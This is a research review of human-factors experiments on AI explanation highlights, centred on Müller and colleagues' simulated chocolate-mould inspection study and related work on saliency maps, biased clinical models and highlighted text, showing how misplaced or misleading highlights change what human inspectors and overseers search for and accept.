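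## A direct test: explanation highlights in simulated factory inspection

Müller and colleagues tested whether a classifier's verdict is enough to keep people searching when they find nothing inside a misplaced AI highlight. Their participants inspected moulds of chocolate bars and always saw a simulated classifier's verdict, "faulty" or "okay". In half of the trials with AI help, every "faulty" verdict also came with a box around the supposed fault. People missed more faults when the box was in the wrong place than when they saw the same verdict with no box. This matched the most important of the predictions the researchers had drawn from cueing research.

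### The inspection task

Thirty people took part in each of two experiments at TU Dresden. Each trial began with a 1.5-second message giving the verdict. A picture of a mould with 81 bars in three rows then appeared, and participants had five seconds to press a key for "faulty" or "okay". A faulty mould had one small defect in one bar. The red box covered about 1% of the mould, so when it was misplaced, participants still had nearly all of the mould to search.

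The researchers wrote the verdicts and placed the boxes by hand, because a real classifier would not have made each kind of error in the numbers they needed. Two thirds of the moulds contained a fault. The verdict was right for 80% of the moulds. This included 70% of all moulds where the box was also right, meaning that it marked the fault or was absent because the mould was sound. The other 10% had a right verdict but a misplaced box.

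For each mould that some participants saw with a misplaced box, others saw the same mould and verdict without a box. This comparison separates the effect of the box from that of the verdict.

The first experiment used six kinds of fault, and some were much easier to see than others. People made errors on 4% of moulds with air bubbles but 45% of moulds with fractures. The experiment also included blocks of trials without AI help, which may have encouraged people to rely on their own searching. For the second experiment, the researchers removed those blocks, used only fractures, and pasted copies of one bar over the other 80 to make the background uniform. They also increased the number of moulds in each half from 90 to 150, which makes the second experiment the better evidence. Müller and colleagues published both experiments in 2024 in *Human Factors and Ergonomics in Manufacturing & Service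 Industries*.

### Effects on errors

The table shows the percentage of moulds that people judged wrongly. For the verdict-only columns, where nobody saw a box, the "misplaced highlight" row gives the results for the matching moulds with a correct verdict.

| Outcome | Share of moulds | Experiment 1, verdict only | Experiment 1, verdict and box | Experiment 2, verdict only | Experiment 2, verdict and box |
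|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct detection | 46.7% | 19.3 | 5.0 | 32.7 | 1.9 |
| Misplaced highlight | 10% | 17.2 | 27.4 | 29.3 | 54.1 |
| Miss by the AI | 10% | 23.3 | 25.9 | 43.1 | 50.9 |
| Correct rejection | 23.3% | 1.9 | 1.1 | 2.8 | 2.2 |
| False alarm by the AI | 10% | 7.9 | 8.1 | 9.5 | 6.7 |

Only the changes in the first two rows are statistically significant. In the second experiment, each person had 15 faults to find where the box was misplaced. They missed about eight of these on average, compared with about four when the same verdict came without a box.

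The boxes still helped overall, because most of them were right. Across all moulds, they reduced the error rate from 14.3% to 8.7% in the first experiment and from 24.3% to 12.5% in the second. Responses were also faster with the boxes, especially in the second experiment, where the average response time fell from 3.4 to 2.2 seconds. In the first experiment, people with only the verdict made about as many errors as people with no AI help.

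The benefit of a correct box and the harm from a wrong one both more than doubled in the second experiment, where the faults were harder to see on average. This fits the prediction that misplaced highlights do the most harm when the target is faint, although the experiments also differed in other ways.

Cueing theory also predicted that boxes would make people report faults that weren't there, but the boxes had no clear effect on errors when the AI raised a false alarm. Müller and colleagues point out that nothing on these moulds resembled a fault, so people could easily see when a box contained none. The laboratory searches showed a similar contrast between vaguely defined masses and the letter T. People even dismissed false alarms faster with the boxes, by about half a second in the first experiment and a full second in the second.

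### Where people looked

Müller and colleagues had also predicted that people would respond faster when a box was misplaced, because they would check it and stop. Response times hardly changed in either experiment, but eye tracking showed that people divided their time differently.

In the second experiment, people looked at the rest of the mould for 1.6 seconds when the box was misplaced, compared with 2.6 seconds when there was no box. They looked at the fault on 53.6% of moulds with a misplaced box, compared with 74.9% of moulds without a box. The first experiment had the same pattern with smaller differences (75.5% against 85.8%). People used most of the time they saved on the rest of the mould to inspect the empty box.

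The drop in how often people looked at the fault is almost as large as the rise in errors. In the first experiment, both changed by about 10 percentage points. In the second, the rate of looking at the fault fell by 21 points and errors rose by 25. Most of the extra errors therefore seem to be search errors, in which the person never looks at the target. This favours the theory that people stop searching early over the theory that they see the fault and discount it because it is outside the box.

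The eye data are not fully conclusive. People often look directly at a fault because they have half noticed it out of the corner of their eye. If a misplaced box makes them less responsive to these glimpses, they will look at fewer faults even if they search for just as long. In the second experiment, people must have looked at the fault and still answered "okay" on at least 8% of moulds with a misplaced box, so failing to look at the fault cannot explain all the errors.

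False alarms are a cleaner test of early quitting because people could not end the search by finding a fault. In the second experiment, people searched the mould for 3.9 seconds before deciding when there was no box, but searched the area outside an empty box for only 2.1 seconds.

The result was not due to a few careless participants. Search times varied gradually from person to person, and few people skipped the rest of the mould entirely. In the second experiment, individual error rates for misplaced boxes covered almost the whole possible range. People who often passed these moulds tended to respond quickly, though nobody seemed to accept the AI's verdicts blindly.

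### Overruling a right verdict

The AI was right about every mould that had a misplaced box, so the extra errors came from people overruling it. This differs from the more familiar worry that a convincing highlight will make people accept the AI's mistakes.

These experiments give little support to that worry. When the second experiment's error rates are weighted by the number of moulds of each kind, the average participant accepted about eight wrong verdicts in 150 without boxes and about nine with them. The evidence is least settled for faults that the AI missed. In both experiments, people overlooked slightly more of these when the system could show boxes. Neither increase was statistically significant, but a small real effect could have gone undetected. The eye-tracking data suggest there was no such effect, because people looked at these faults just as often in both conditions.

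Boxes also reduced how often people overruled correct verdicts. Without boxes, the average participant in the second experiment wrongly overruled about 27 "faulty" verdicts in 150 moulds. With boxes, the number fell to about nine, about eight of which involved a misplaced box. The marks in Drew, Cunningham and Wolfe's letter search concentrated errors in the same way.

In the second experiment, someone who accepted every verdict from the system would have made 30 errors in 150 moulds. Participants who checked the verdicts made about 36 errors without boxes, which was worse than not checking at all, and 19 when boxes marked the suspected fault.

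More worryingly for a factory, the same arithmetic shows that about 37% of the moulds that inspectors passed after finding an empty box in the second experiment contained a fault, compared with about 18% of those passed after an "okay" verdict in the same block. A factory with similar error rates would therefore gain more from a second check of overruled "faulty" verdicts than from the same number of checks on agreed "okay" ones.

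Participants did not accept verdicts without checking them, and Müller and colleagues conclude from this that overreliance was not a problem in their study. But participants evidently relied on the box for where the evidence for a verdict should be, and they searched less elsewhere when the evidence wasn't in the box.

### Misplaced highlights compared with misses

With boxes available, people overlooked 54.1% of the faults that had a misplaced box and 50.9% of those the AI had missed altogether. The figures were also close in the first experiment (27.4% and 25.9%). Müller and colleagues therefore suggest that misplaced highlights were no more of a problem than misses. On this view, the drop in performance is large because people do fairly well with a correct verdict alone, so their performance has more room to fall.

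Someone who wants to know which failures leave the most faults undetected can treat the two as roughly equal. But for someone deciding whether to display a doubtful highlight, the relevant comparison is the same verdict with no highlight, and the misplaced box raised errors from 29.3% to 54.1%. People who saw a misplaced box with a correct "faulty" verdict also missed more faults than people without boxes did when the AI wrongly said "okay" (43.1%), so the box more than cancelled the benefit of the correct verdict.

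The break-even validity, above which highlights help people find more faults on balance, can be calculated from the same error rates:

$$\frac{10.2}{14.3 + 10.2} \approx 0.42 \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{24.8}{30.8 + 24.8} \approx 0.45$$

The two figures are for the first and second experiments, respectively. When a faulty mould had a box, the box was on the fault 82% of the time, far above either threshold. The calculation leaves out moulds without a box, but including them doesn't change the conclusion. In the second experiment, people missed about 34% of all faults when they saw only the verdict and 17% when they also saw boxes.

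The second figure matches the 0.45 calculated for the reliable red circles in Moher and colleagues' experiment. A system with 50% validity still might not help in a factory, because the benefit of correct boxes and the harm from misplaced ones would both change as people learned how often the boxes were wrong. Müller and colleagues used only one level of validity, so their study cannot show whether each misplaced highlight does more harm when such highlights are rarer.

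### Why people stopped at an empty box

Müller and colleagues suggest that participants may not have known that a correct verdict could come with a misplaced box. Nobody had told them how accurate the system was, and their ten practice trials included only correct verdicts and no boxes. If people assumed that the box showed the basis for the verdict, an empty box would seem to prove the verdict wrong.

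The researchers compare this with a photograph of a dog in which the AI highlights the grass. A viewer would conclude that something was wrong with the AI or its explanation, without doubting that the animal was a dog. But a dog is easy to see, whereas a person has to search the mould to confirm a hairline fracture outside the highlight. The researchers therefore also suggest that people knew the highlight might be wrong but judged that a full search wasn't worth the effort.

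The probabilities in the experiment count against the explanation that participants were only using their effort efficiently. Misplaced boxes and false alarms were equally common, so an empty box left a 50% chance of a fault elsewhere. After an "okay" verdict, the chance of a fault was only 30%. An inspector who put effort where a fault was most likely would have searched longer after an empty box, but participants searched for less time. In the second experiment, they took 3.5 seconds to answer when a sound mould came with an "okay" verdict, but spent only 2.1 seconds on the rest of a sound mould when it came with an empty box.

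Participants could not have known the true rates, but the faults they found should have suggested the same pattern. In the second experiment, they correctly reported a fault after about 23% of empty boxes and about 15% of "okay" verdicts. They more likely misunderstood what an empty box meant than made a good estimate and acted on it.

Participants may also have had a rough time limit for each mould. When the system could show boxes, they took a similar total time over sound moulds whether there was an empty box (2.4 seconds in the first experiment and 3.1 in the second) or no box (2.3 and 3.5 seconds). Checking the box may have used up time they would otherwise have spent searching. When the system never showed boxes, a "faulty" verdict made people search sound moulds for longer than an "okay" verdict did. An empty box removed most or all of that extra searching.

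If misunderstanding is the main cause, telling inspectors that an empty box does not prove the verdict wrong should help. No one has tested this in the chocolate task, but a similar warning did not fully protect the airport screeners in Huegli and colleagues' study. Inspectors may also need a rule to search the whole product before they overrule a "faulty" verdict.

### Would the result hold in a factory?

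The artificial conditions could have made the harm look either larger or smaller than it would be in practice.

The high fault rate probably kept people searching. If only 2% of moulds were faulty and the AI had the same error rates, an empty box would leave about a 1% chance of a fault elsewhere, instead of the 50% in the experiment. Inspectors would have a much better reason to stop, so they would probably miss a larger share of the faults outside boxes, though there would be far fewer such faults. Müller and colleagues note that a high fault rate may be realistic if inspectors see only the images that the AI is unsure about.

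The effect of the five-second deadline is harder to predict. After a false alarm with a box, people answered in 3.1 seconds on average, so the deadline did not directly cut off most of these searches. But people may have hurried because of the limit, in which case misplaced boxes would do less harm in a slower-paced job. However, people without boxes took 4.1 seconds over the same moulds, close to the limit. With more time, they might have found more of the faults, widening the gap between them and people with misplaced boxes. The researchers also excluded trials on which people ran out of time, about 4% of the total in the second experiment. If most of these were difficult searches without a box, excluding them made the verdict-only results look better than they were.

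The boxes were also tidier than real explanations. A misplaced box was always at least a few bars away from the fault and surrounded normal chocolate. A real saliency map might spread over a wide area or land just beside the fault, where it could still guide the inspector to it. It might also mark a shadow or stain that resembles a fault, which would take longer to rule out and could cause commission errors. The researchers also assigned the AI's errors without regard to difficulty, whereas real systems tend to fail on cases that people also find hard.

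Participants could not tell these boxes from ordinary location cues, and Müller and colleagues suggest that sceptical readers treat the work as a cueing study. The study is therefore a good test of whether misplaced cues still impair performance when a mark comes with a verdict. It is a much weaker test of explanations produced by real software, and *How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance* (Müller, 2024), a review of 68 user studies, excluded experiments with simulated AI.

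The participants came from a university pool, and professional inspectors might search more systematically. *Explainable AI improves task performance* (2024) found that domain experts doing manufacturing and medical inspection performed better overall with heatmaps than with a verdict alone. Misplaced highlights could still hurt experts' performance, since highlights in the chocolate experiments improved performance overall but worsened it when misplaced.

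### Follow-up work on chocolate

*Explainable artificial intelligence for fault diagnosis*, the German Research Foundation (DFG) description of the grant behind the project, predicted more specifically that people would rely too much on highlights when a product had additional faults outside the highlighted area. In that situation, the person checks the highlighted area, finds a real fault and has good reason to think the system is working.

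Müller and three colleagues tested this with moulds that could contain several faults, only some of which were highlighted. In their 2024 paper, they report that a small subset of participants stopped looking for more faults when the system had highlighted one. This effect was weaker than that of misplaced boxes, which was large on average and varied gradually between people. How much this matters depends on the job. One fault is enough to discard a mould, but a technician trying to work out what went wrong with a machine may need to find them all.

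The publication list on TU Dresden's *Romy Müller* page includes the several-faults study only as a 2023 conference talk, so the numbers needed to judge it are unpublished. The grant also planned a field study with experts in a real plant, but no title in the list matches it. Müller has since turned to other kinds of explanation. In *When more precision is worse*, for example, a simulated AI classified images of railway trespassers as dangerous or not and explained its decisions by showing similar images.

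### Wrong explanations for right answers in other tasks

A bad explanation can also lead people away from a right answer in tasks that involve no visual search. In *Explanations considered harmful*, Cabitza, Fregosi and colleagues (2024) gave 22 master's students 19 logic puzzles with answers and explanations from a simulated chatbot. Thirteen of the answers were right, but six of those came with a misleading explanation. In one puzzle, the chatbot correctly picked "flowers" as the odd word out but explained that the other words were colours, when they were names of flowers.

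When the AI's answer was right, students did significantly worse if the explanation was misleading than if it was good. The weaker students' performance dropped more. The researchers call this the "XAI halo effect" (XAI means explainable AI), because a poor impression of the explanation also lowers people's opinion of the advice. But students were about as confident in their answers either way, which suggests that many of them didn't notice anything wrong with the explanations.

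The study was small, and the good and misleading explanations came with different puzzles, which may not have been equally hard. It also had no condition in which the right answer came without an explanation. Some of the difference could therefore reflect help from good explanations rather than harm from misleading ones. Cueing experiments use neutral cues to separate these two effects.

Kayser, Menzat and colleagues (2024) did include a condition without explanations in *Fool Me Once*. They asked 85 doctors and medical students to judge 80 chest X-rays each. The AI suggested one finding per image, either alone or with a saliency map, a written explanation or both. About 70% of its suggestions were right. Three radiologists rated how much of each explanation was clinically correct, not whether it faithfully described the model.

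Participants performed worse when the AI was right but its explanation contained a lot of incorrect information. In one example, the AI correctly identified aspiration (inhaled food or fluid), but participants were less accurate with the poorly rated explanations than with the suggestion alone. This resembles the chocolate result, but an interrupted search is less likely to be the cause here. Participants already knew which finding to look for and had to decide whether the image supported it, so a poor explanation could make them doubt the suggestion directly.

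Kayser and colleagues also found that when the AI's suggestion was wrong but its explanation was clinically accurate, the explanation misled people into agreeing. This effect was absent in the chocolate factory. An accurate description of a real shadow on an X-ray can make the wrong diagnosis more convincing, but an empty box on a sound mould gives an inspector no reason to believe there is a fault.

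## User studies of saliency maps for image classifiers

Müller and colleagues placed the boxes in their chocolate experiments by hand. Many other researchers have tested people with saliency maps from real classifiers, though few studied search or separated well-placed maps from misplaced ones. On average, the maps add little to what people achieve with the classifier's label alone. This is compatible with the cueing findings because most of the tasks involved little searching. In these studies, unlike in cueing experiments, a highlight on an irrelevant area could also warn people that the classifier is using the wrong evidence.

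### How often maps helped

Müller's review covers 68 user studies from 52 publications, found in a search in February 2024. All the studies measured what people did, such as how accurately they classified images. Müller left out ratings of how much people liked or trusted the maps.

Forty-seven of the studies compared saliency maps with a condition without them. Of these, 26 (55%) found that the maps helped, 33 (70%) found no effect and 14 (30%) found that they did harm. The percentages add up to more than 100% because a study could find different effects for different images. A small benefit in one condition counts the same as a large benefit throughout, so the percentages don't show how much maps help on average. Only about half of the 68 studies reported a statistical analysis, so the quality of the evidence also varies.

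The results depended heavily on the task, and maps helped more often when people judged the AI than when they judged the image. In 37 studies, people judged the AI, for example by predicting which label it would choose or deciding whether to recommend it. In 27 studies, they judged the image, for example by naming a bird species or diagnosing a disease. Four studies included both kinds of task.

Müller's explanation is that a saliency map shows which parts of an image the classifier relied on, but not how it used them. A map can therefore help someone check whether the classifier used the animal or the background, but is much less useful to someone who can already see the animal and doesn't know its species. In one of the reviewed studies, by Chu and colleagues, maps didn't help people estimate age from faces, presumably because everyone knew where to look and the hard part was judging age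 from features such as wrinkles. Distorted maps didn't affect accuracy either.

Maps did help with images when people didn't know where the relevant features were. People who saw maps while learning to tell similar categories apart did better in a later test. Puri and colleagues tested maps with experienced chess players. One kind of map improved the players' choice of moves, while two others made it worse by highlighting too few or too many positions. The players could also overlook important features that the maps left unmarked, which resembles the harm from a misplaced cue.

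One condition for applying cueing research to AI highlights is that the error must be harder to find than to recognise. These results are consistent with that condition, but they do not test what happens when it is met. Müller had to exclude the studies of target detection because their designs did not separate the benefit of the map from the benefit of the AI's advice. The review therefore provides little evidence about the kind of task in which misplaced highlights should do most harm.

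### The average effect on decisions

*How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) combines 33 studies from 27 articles to estimate an effect size. All the studies measured how often people made the right decision. They covered several types of explanation, including feature attributions such as saliency maps, which show how much each part of the input contributed to the output.

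Haag expressed the results as Hedges' g, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, with a correction for small samples. People with AI advice and an explanation outperformed people with no help by 0.52 (95% confidence interval 0.28 to 0.76, about 4,589 participants). If scores follow a bell curve, the average person with this help would outscore about 70% of people without it.

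Most of that gain probably comes from the advice. People who got an explanation with the advice did only 0.09 better (0.01 to 0.16, 7,706 participants) than people who got the same kind of advice alone. On the same assumption, the average person with an explanation would do better than about 54% of those without one.

Even this small gain may be an overestimate. Haag rated each study's risk of bias from problems such as unclear random assignment or selective reporting. The estimated gain over advice alone was 0.28 in studies with a high risk, 0.11 in those with some concerns and 0.05 in those with a low risk. The last figure was not significantly different from zero. The type of explanation made no significant difference.

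An average close to zero could mean that explanations hardly affect decisions, or that good explanations help about as much as bad ones hurt. Haag's analysis cannot distinguish these possibilities because it does not separate good explanations from bad ones. It also excludes experiments, like the one in the chocolate factory, in which the same people worked both with and without explanations.

*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a literature review, describes a similar result among specialists. In the experiment, 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. They were right 82.5% of the time alone, 87.7% with the AI's prediction, and 88.5% with both the prediction and a saliency map. The improvement from adding the map was not statistically significant.

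### Accepting or rejecting a label

Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, asked 320 lay people to decide whether a classifier's label was right, as overseers often must. Each person saw a photograph, the classifier's label and its confidence score. Some also saw a heatmap or three similar images from the classifier's training data. Half judged labels for everyday images from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and the other half judged dog-breed labels.

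Two of the heatmaps, Grad-CAM and Extremal Perturbation, explained the classifier's decision. Extremal Perturbation searches for the areas that best preserve the classifier's score for the label. A third heatmap came from a separate program that marks the most conspicuous object in any photograph without using the classifier. The table shows how often people judged the label correctly.

| What people saw besides the label and confidence score | Everyday images | Dog breeds |
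|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 72.4% | 61.7% |
| Grad-CAM | 72.6% | 60.6% |
| Extremal Perturbation | 73.9% | 56.7% |
| Map of the most conspicuous object | 72.1% | 61.7% |
| Three similar training images | 76.1% | 57.2% |

On everyday images, accuracy did not differ significantly between the three heatmaps, so people did about as well with a map that contained no information about the classifier as with the other two. On dogs, people who saw Extremal Perturbation or the similar images did significantly worse than people who saw neither. Two thirds of the images in the pool had wrong labels, some because the researchers had altered the images to fool the classifier. Someone who rejected every label in a representative sample of that pool would have scored 67%, which is higher than any group scored on dogs.

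The maps looked more useful when Nguyen and colleagues left out the altered images and weighted the rest by how often each kind occurs in practice. With this weighting, people were right about 85% of the time on everyday images with the confidence score alone and up to 89% with a heatmap. People shown the map of the most conspicuous object also did better than the AI alone, so the gain did not depend on learning how the classifier worked.

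One explanation is that heatmaps made people more willing to accept labels, which would help when most labels are right and hurt when most are wrong. In signal detection terms, the maps would have changed people's criterion without making them better at telling right labels from wrong ones. Müller likewise suggests that the maps made people more likely to agree with the AI when they didn't recognise what was in the picture. The classifier was an older network that labels about 73% of ImageNet images correctly, so a tendency to accept labels would do less harm with a more accurate classifier.

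Nguyen and colleagues also measured how well each map matched the position of the object in correctly labelled photographs. These scores were a poor predictor of how accurately people judged the labels. People rarely have to search for the object in a photograph, so a map that misses it does little harm. The result therefore doesn't show that misplaced highlights are harmless in tasks where people do have to search.

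### When a misplaced highlight is useful

A cue in a search experiment is useful only if it helps people find the target. A saliency map can also be useful when it misses the target, because it may show that the classifier relied on something irrelevant. In a well-known example, a map showed that a classifier identified wolves by the snow behind them. An auditor deciding whether that classifier is fit for use could learn from the map that it may fail on a wolf in a forest.

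An overseer has a narrower question, which is whether the label on this image is right. For a misplaced map to help with that, misplaced maps must be more common when the label is wrong. Let $w$ be the share of labels that are wrong, $b$ the share of wrong labels that come with a misplaced map, and $a$ the share of right labels that do. After seeing a misplaced map, the chance that the label is wrong is

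$$\frac{wb}{wb + (1-w)a}$$

Suppose 30% of labels are wrong, and 80% of the wrong labels and 30% of the right ones have misplaced maps. A label with a misplaced map then has a 53% chance of being wrong. If misplaced maps were equally common with right and wrong labels, that chance would stay at 30%, and a misplaced map would be no additional reason to doubt the label.

In Akter and colleagues' brain-scan study, about 6% of labels were wrong and about 73% of maps had their peak outside the tumour. Even if every wrong label came with one of those maps, only about 8% of the labels with such maps would be wrong (6 out of 73). An overseer who rejected a label because the map's peak was outside the tumour would therefore be mistaken more than nine times out of ten. An auditor with the same maps would still have good reason to investigate what the classifier was using.

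People in the chocolate experiments seem to have confused these two questions when they rejected a correct verdict because the box was empty.

### Detecting shortcuts

Auditors look for spurious signals, features that go with a label in the training data but have no real connection with it, such as a hospital's tag on an X-ray. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) trained classifiers to use such signals and tested whether explanations revealed them.

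Two hundred people assessed dog-breed classifiers, some of which relied on a shortcut while others worked normally. About half of the participants had trained a machine-learning model before. The researchers told one group that there might be a shortcut and the other group nothing. Participants then rated how likely they were to recommend the classifier, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). The table gives the median ratings.

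| Explanation | Normal classifier, not warned | Normal classifier, warned | Shortcut classifier, not warned | Shortcut classifier, warned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Saliency map | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Concept scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Concept scores measure how strongly the classifier's output depends on a feature that a person named in advance, such as the tag. Only people who had both these scores and a warning gave the shortcut classifier a median rating below the midpoint.

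Adebayo and colleagues conclude that saliency maps were ineffective. Müller counts the same study as evidence of a benefit. People with maps rated the shortcut classifier lower than the normal one, while people given neither explanations nor a warning rated both the same. Both readings fit the table. The maps might help an auditor choose the better of two classifiers, but a median rating of 3 would not reliably keep a faulty one out of use.

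In further tests without participants, the researchers compared real maps with an ideal map that marked only the shortcut, scoring similarity on a scale where 1 means identical. For hand X-rays with a hospital tag, the maps scored 0.65 to 0.81 when the classifier relied on the tag, but still scored 0.46 to 0.61 on the same X-rays when a normal classifier did not use it. On dog photographs with a tag, the simplest kind of map matched the ideal slightly better for the normal classifier (0.76) than for the one that used the shortcut (0.71). An auditor who saw that kind of map highlight a tag could therefore easily conclude that a sound classifier relied on it.

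A map also can't highlight a tag that isn't in the image, so an auditor who doesn't choose the right examples may never see the problem. Some shortcuts are hard to see even in the right examples. For instance, the maps did not reliably reveal when a classifier was using a slight blur in the background. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) gives more reason for optimism about detecting unknown shortcuts with some kinds of explanation, but its evidence comes from automated tests, not users.

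Professional developers have more positive experiences. In interviews that Müller reviews, they described using maps to form and test ideas about what a classifier relies on. But some stopped looking for bugs after a few examples had revealed an apparent problem. Similarly, a few participants in the chocolate research found one highlighted fault and did not look for others.

### Predicting the AI's mistakes

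Someone who understands a system well should be able to predict where it will fail. *Do Saliency-Based Explainable AI Methods Help Us Understand AI's Decisions?* (Qi, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tested whether saliency maps help people do this, using a program that finds vehicles in pictures of traffic. During training, all 68 participants saw which vehicles the program had found, which it had missed and where it had reported a vehicle that wasn't there. One group also saw saliency maps. Before and after the training, participants looked at new pictures and clicked on everything they thought the program would report.

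After training, people predicted more of the program's false alarms, but they were no better at telling the vehicles it would find from those it would miss. The maps made no measurable difference to either result. Both groups also got better at predicting whether covering part of a vehicle would change the program's output, but the maps did not help with this.

Qi and colleagues found that people already looked at the features the program relied on, so the maps added little. Saliency maps also usually highlight nothing for an object the program has missed, so even a faithful map would not help an overseer catch a missed pedestrian.

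For image classifiers, the choice of map may matter more. Kares, Speith and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes for a Good Saliency Map?*, randomly gave 166 people one of three kinds of map and asked them to judge how accurate a classifier was. Grad-CAM helped people most, but Guided Backpropagation scored best on mathematical measures of quality. The three groups were equally satisfied with their maps and trusted them equally. A developer who chose a map by its mathematical scores or by users' opinions could miss the one that helps people most.

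### Clinicians and biased models

A saliency map that highlights an irrelevant area could help clinicians recognize when to ignore the AI. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) tested whether it does in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*. According to McKnight's Senior Living, a trade publication, 457 clinicians used descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure to judge how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was the cause. Each clinician saw three predictions from a standard AI model and three from deliberately biased models. About half also saw image-based explanations.

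Without AI, clinicians were right 73.0% of the time. The standard model raised their accuracy by 2.9 percentage points without explanations and by 4.4 points with them. The biased models lowered it by 11.3 points. With explanations, the loss was still about nine points, according to AuntMinnie's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy*.

The explanations should have warned clinicians about the biased models, because they showed that the models were using irrelevant information, such as low bone density in patients over 80, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*. But the biased models lowered clinicians' accuracy by eleven points, and the explanations recovered only about two of them. That is not much more than the 1.5 points the explanations added when the model was sound. If clinicians had used the highlights to detect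 bias, the explanations should have helped much more with the biased models.

This is the opposite of what happened in the chocolate factory, where people rejected correct verdicts because the highlighted box contained no crack. The highlights may have been easier to interpret in the factory. Anyone can see that a box on a chocolate bar contains no crack, but on a chest X-ray the ribs lie over the lungs, so a coloured patch on bone may look like a patch on lung. The two groups may also have answered differently when unsure. An inspector who has found no fault will naturally answer "okay", whereas a clinician who is unsure of the diagnosis may accept the one the AI offers.

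Kayser and colleagues' chest X-ray study shows that clinicians can sometimes use a poor explanation to spot wrong advice. In one example, the AI wrongly suggested a collapsed area of lung, and participants were more accurate when they saw the poorly rated explanations than when they saw the suggestion alone. Good explanations also helped when the advice was right, by making it more convincing. Kayser and colleagues describe the other two combinations, right advice with a poor explanation and wrong advice with a good one, as harmful.

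Poor explanations therefore made clinicians doubt the AI, which helped when it was wrong and hurt when it was right. Whether this doubt helps overall depends on how often poor explanations accompany wrong advice. The study doesn't show how often that happens in a real hospital, because the researchers chose cases to cover the full range of explanation quality and set the AI's accuracy at 70%.

Written explanations made people rely too much on the AI. Adding a saliency map reduced this overreliance, and the combination was more useful than either one alone. This may be because readers can check the text against the map. If the text describes fluid at the base of the lung but the map highlights the shoulder, the reader has a reason to look again.

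## Experiments with highlighted text

Someone checking a paragraph can read every word, so misplaced highlights might do less harm in text than in a large image. But highlights in text can make a wrong answer look well supported.

### Good and bad highlights in sorting documents

Ramírez, Baez and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding the Impact of Text Highlighting in Crowdsourcing Tasks*, varied the quality of highlights much as cueing researchers vary cue validity. Online workers answered one yes-or-no question about each document. Some judged whether a scientific abstract described a study of older adults, others whether an abstract described technology for online social contact, and others whether an Amazon review was about a book.

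Other workers had highlighted passages to justify their answers. Two researchers rated whether each passage would help a reader to decide, and added highlights where they had too few helpful or unhelpful ones. Four groups then saw helpful highlights on 0%, 33%, 66% or 100% of their documents, and another group saw no highlights. Across all groups, 1,337 workers made about 14,000 judgements, up to 18 each.

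Workers were not significantly more accurate with useful highlights than with no highlights on any of the three questions, but poor highlights sometimes made them less accurate. On the book question, workers did worst when a third of the documents had useful highlights. They did significantly better when none of the highlights were useful, perhaps because they learned to ignore the highlights. Moher and colleagues' unreliable circles were also harmless.

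Highlights had a clearer effect on speed. When all the highlights were useful, the median time on a book review fell from 15.6 to 9.5 seconds. On the technology question, even useless highlights cut the median time from 32.5 to 18.5 seconds. Ramírez and colleagues suggest that these workers dismissed the highlights and looked elsewhere in the text. But then they should have taken about as long as people without highlights, so they more likely read less of each abstract.

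For the technology question, the researchers also broke down the results by the quality of each highlight. The table gives F1 scores, which combine the share of relevant papers that workers found with the share of their "yes" answers that were right. A perfect score is 1, and workers without highlights scored 0.72.

| Documents with useful highlights | Misleading highlight | Uninformative highlight | Partly useful highlight | Good highlight |
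|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.33 | 0.70 | – | – |
| 33% | 0.18 | 0.69 | 0.59 | 0.73 |
| 66% | 0.55 | 0.68 | 0.56 | 0.73 |
| 100% | – | – | 0.71 | 0.74 |

An uninformative highlight is the closest match to an empty box, because it marks text that has no bearing on the question. These highlights barely lowered the score, while misleading highlights, which marked text that could lead a reader to the wrong answer, lowered it substantially. This suggests that highlights in a short text do harm mainly by presenting bad evidence, rather than by drawing attention to the wrong place.

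The table only weakly supports this idea. Each column covers different documents, and a group with few relevant papers tends to get a low F1 score even if people judge it as accurately as any other group. The uneven scores for partly useful highlights also suggest considerable noise. The weighting account predicts that misleading highlights do more harm as they become rarer. The scores don't show this pattern, although workers had little chance to learn how reliable the highlights were in 18 judgements.

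A second experiment used longer tasks and only long abstracts, 83% of which had useful highlights. Highlights cut the median decision time by 34% in one version and 44% in the other, with no significant change in accuracy.

In a third experiment, three computer programs chose the highlights, and only 18% to 62% of these were useful. For every program and every question, F1 scores were 0.02 to 0.06 lower than without highlights. One program had been trained to find the passage that answers a question, and it looked for one even when a paper had none. Its highlights could therefore make an irrelevant paper look relevant.

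### Highlighted evidence in a model's answer

The workers in those experiments had to reach their own answers, whereas an overseer usually sees an answer first and has to decide whether to accept it. The *HoT* experiment tested evidence highlights in the overseer's situation. HoT ("highlighted chain of thought") prompts a language model to repeat the question with the key facts marked, then mark the same facts where it uses them in its reasoning.

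The researchers chose 120 responses to arithmetic word problems and questions about short passages, half of them with correct answers. They randomly assigned 63 students to see responses either with coloured highlights or with the same wording and no highlights. Each student judged ten responses, with up to two minutes for each and no scratch paper.

| | Without highlights | With highlights |
|---|---|---|
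| Average time | 62.4 s | 47.3 s |
| Right answers judged correctly | 78.8% | 84.5% |
| Wrong answers judged correctly | 72.2% | 54.8% |

Students with highlights were faster and accepted more right answers, but they also accepted 45% of the wrong ones, compared with 28% without highlights. In signal detection terms, sensitivity (d′) fell from about 1.4 to 1.1 and the criterion moved from −0.1 to −0.4. The highlights made students more willing to accept answers but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

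Part of the difference may come from the scoring, because the researchers counted running out of time as rejecting the answer, and students without highlights were slower. If extra time-outs explained the whole 6-point difference on right answers and were equally common on wrong answers, they would explain only about 3 points of the 17-point difference on wrong answers. But time-outs may have been more common on wrong answers, and individual students' scores varied widely.

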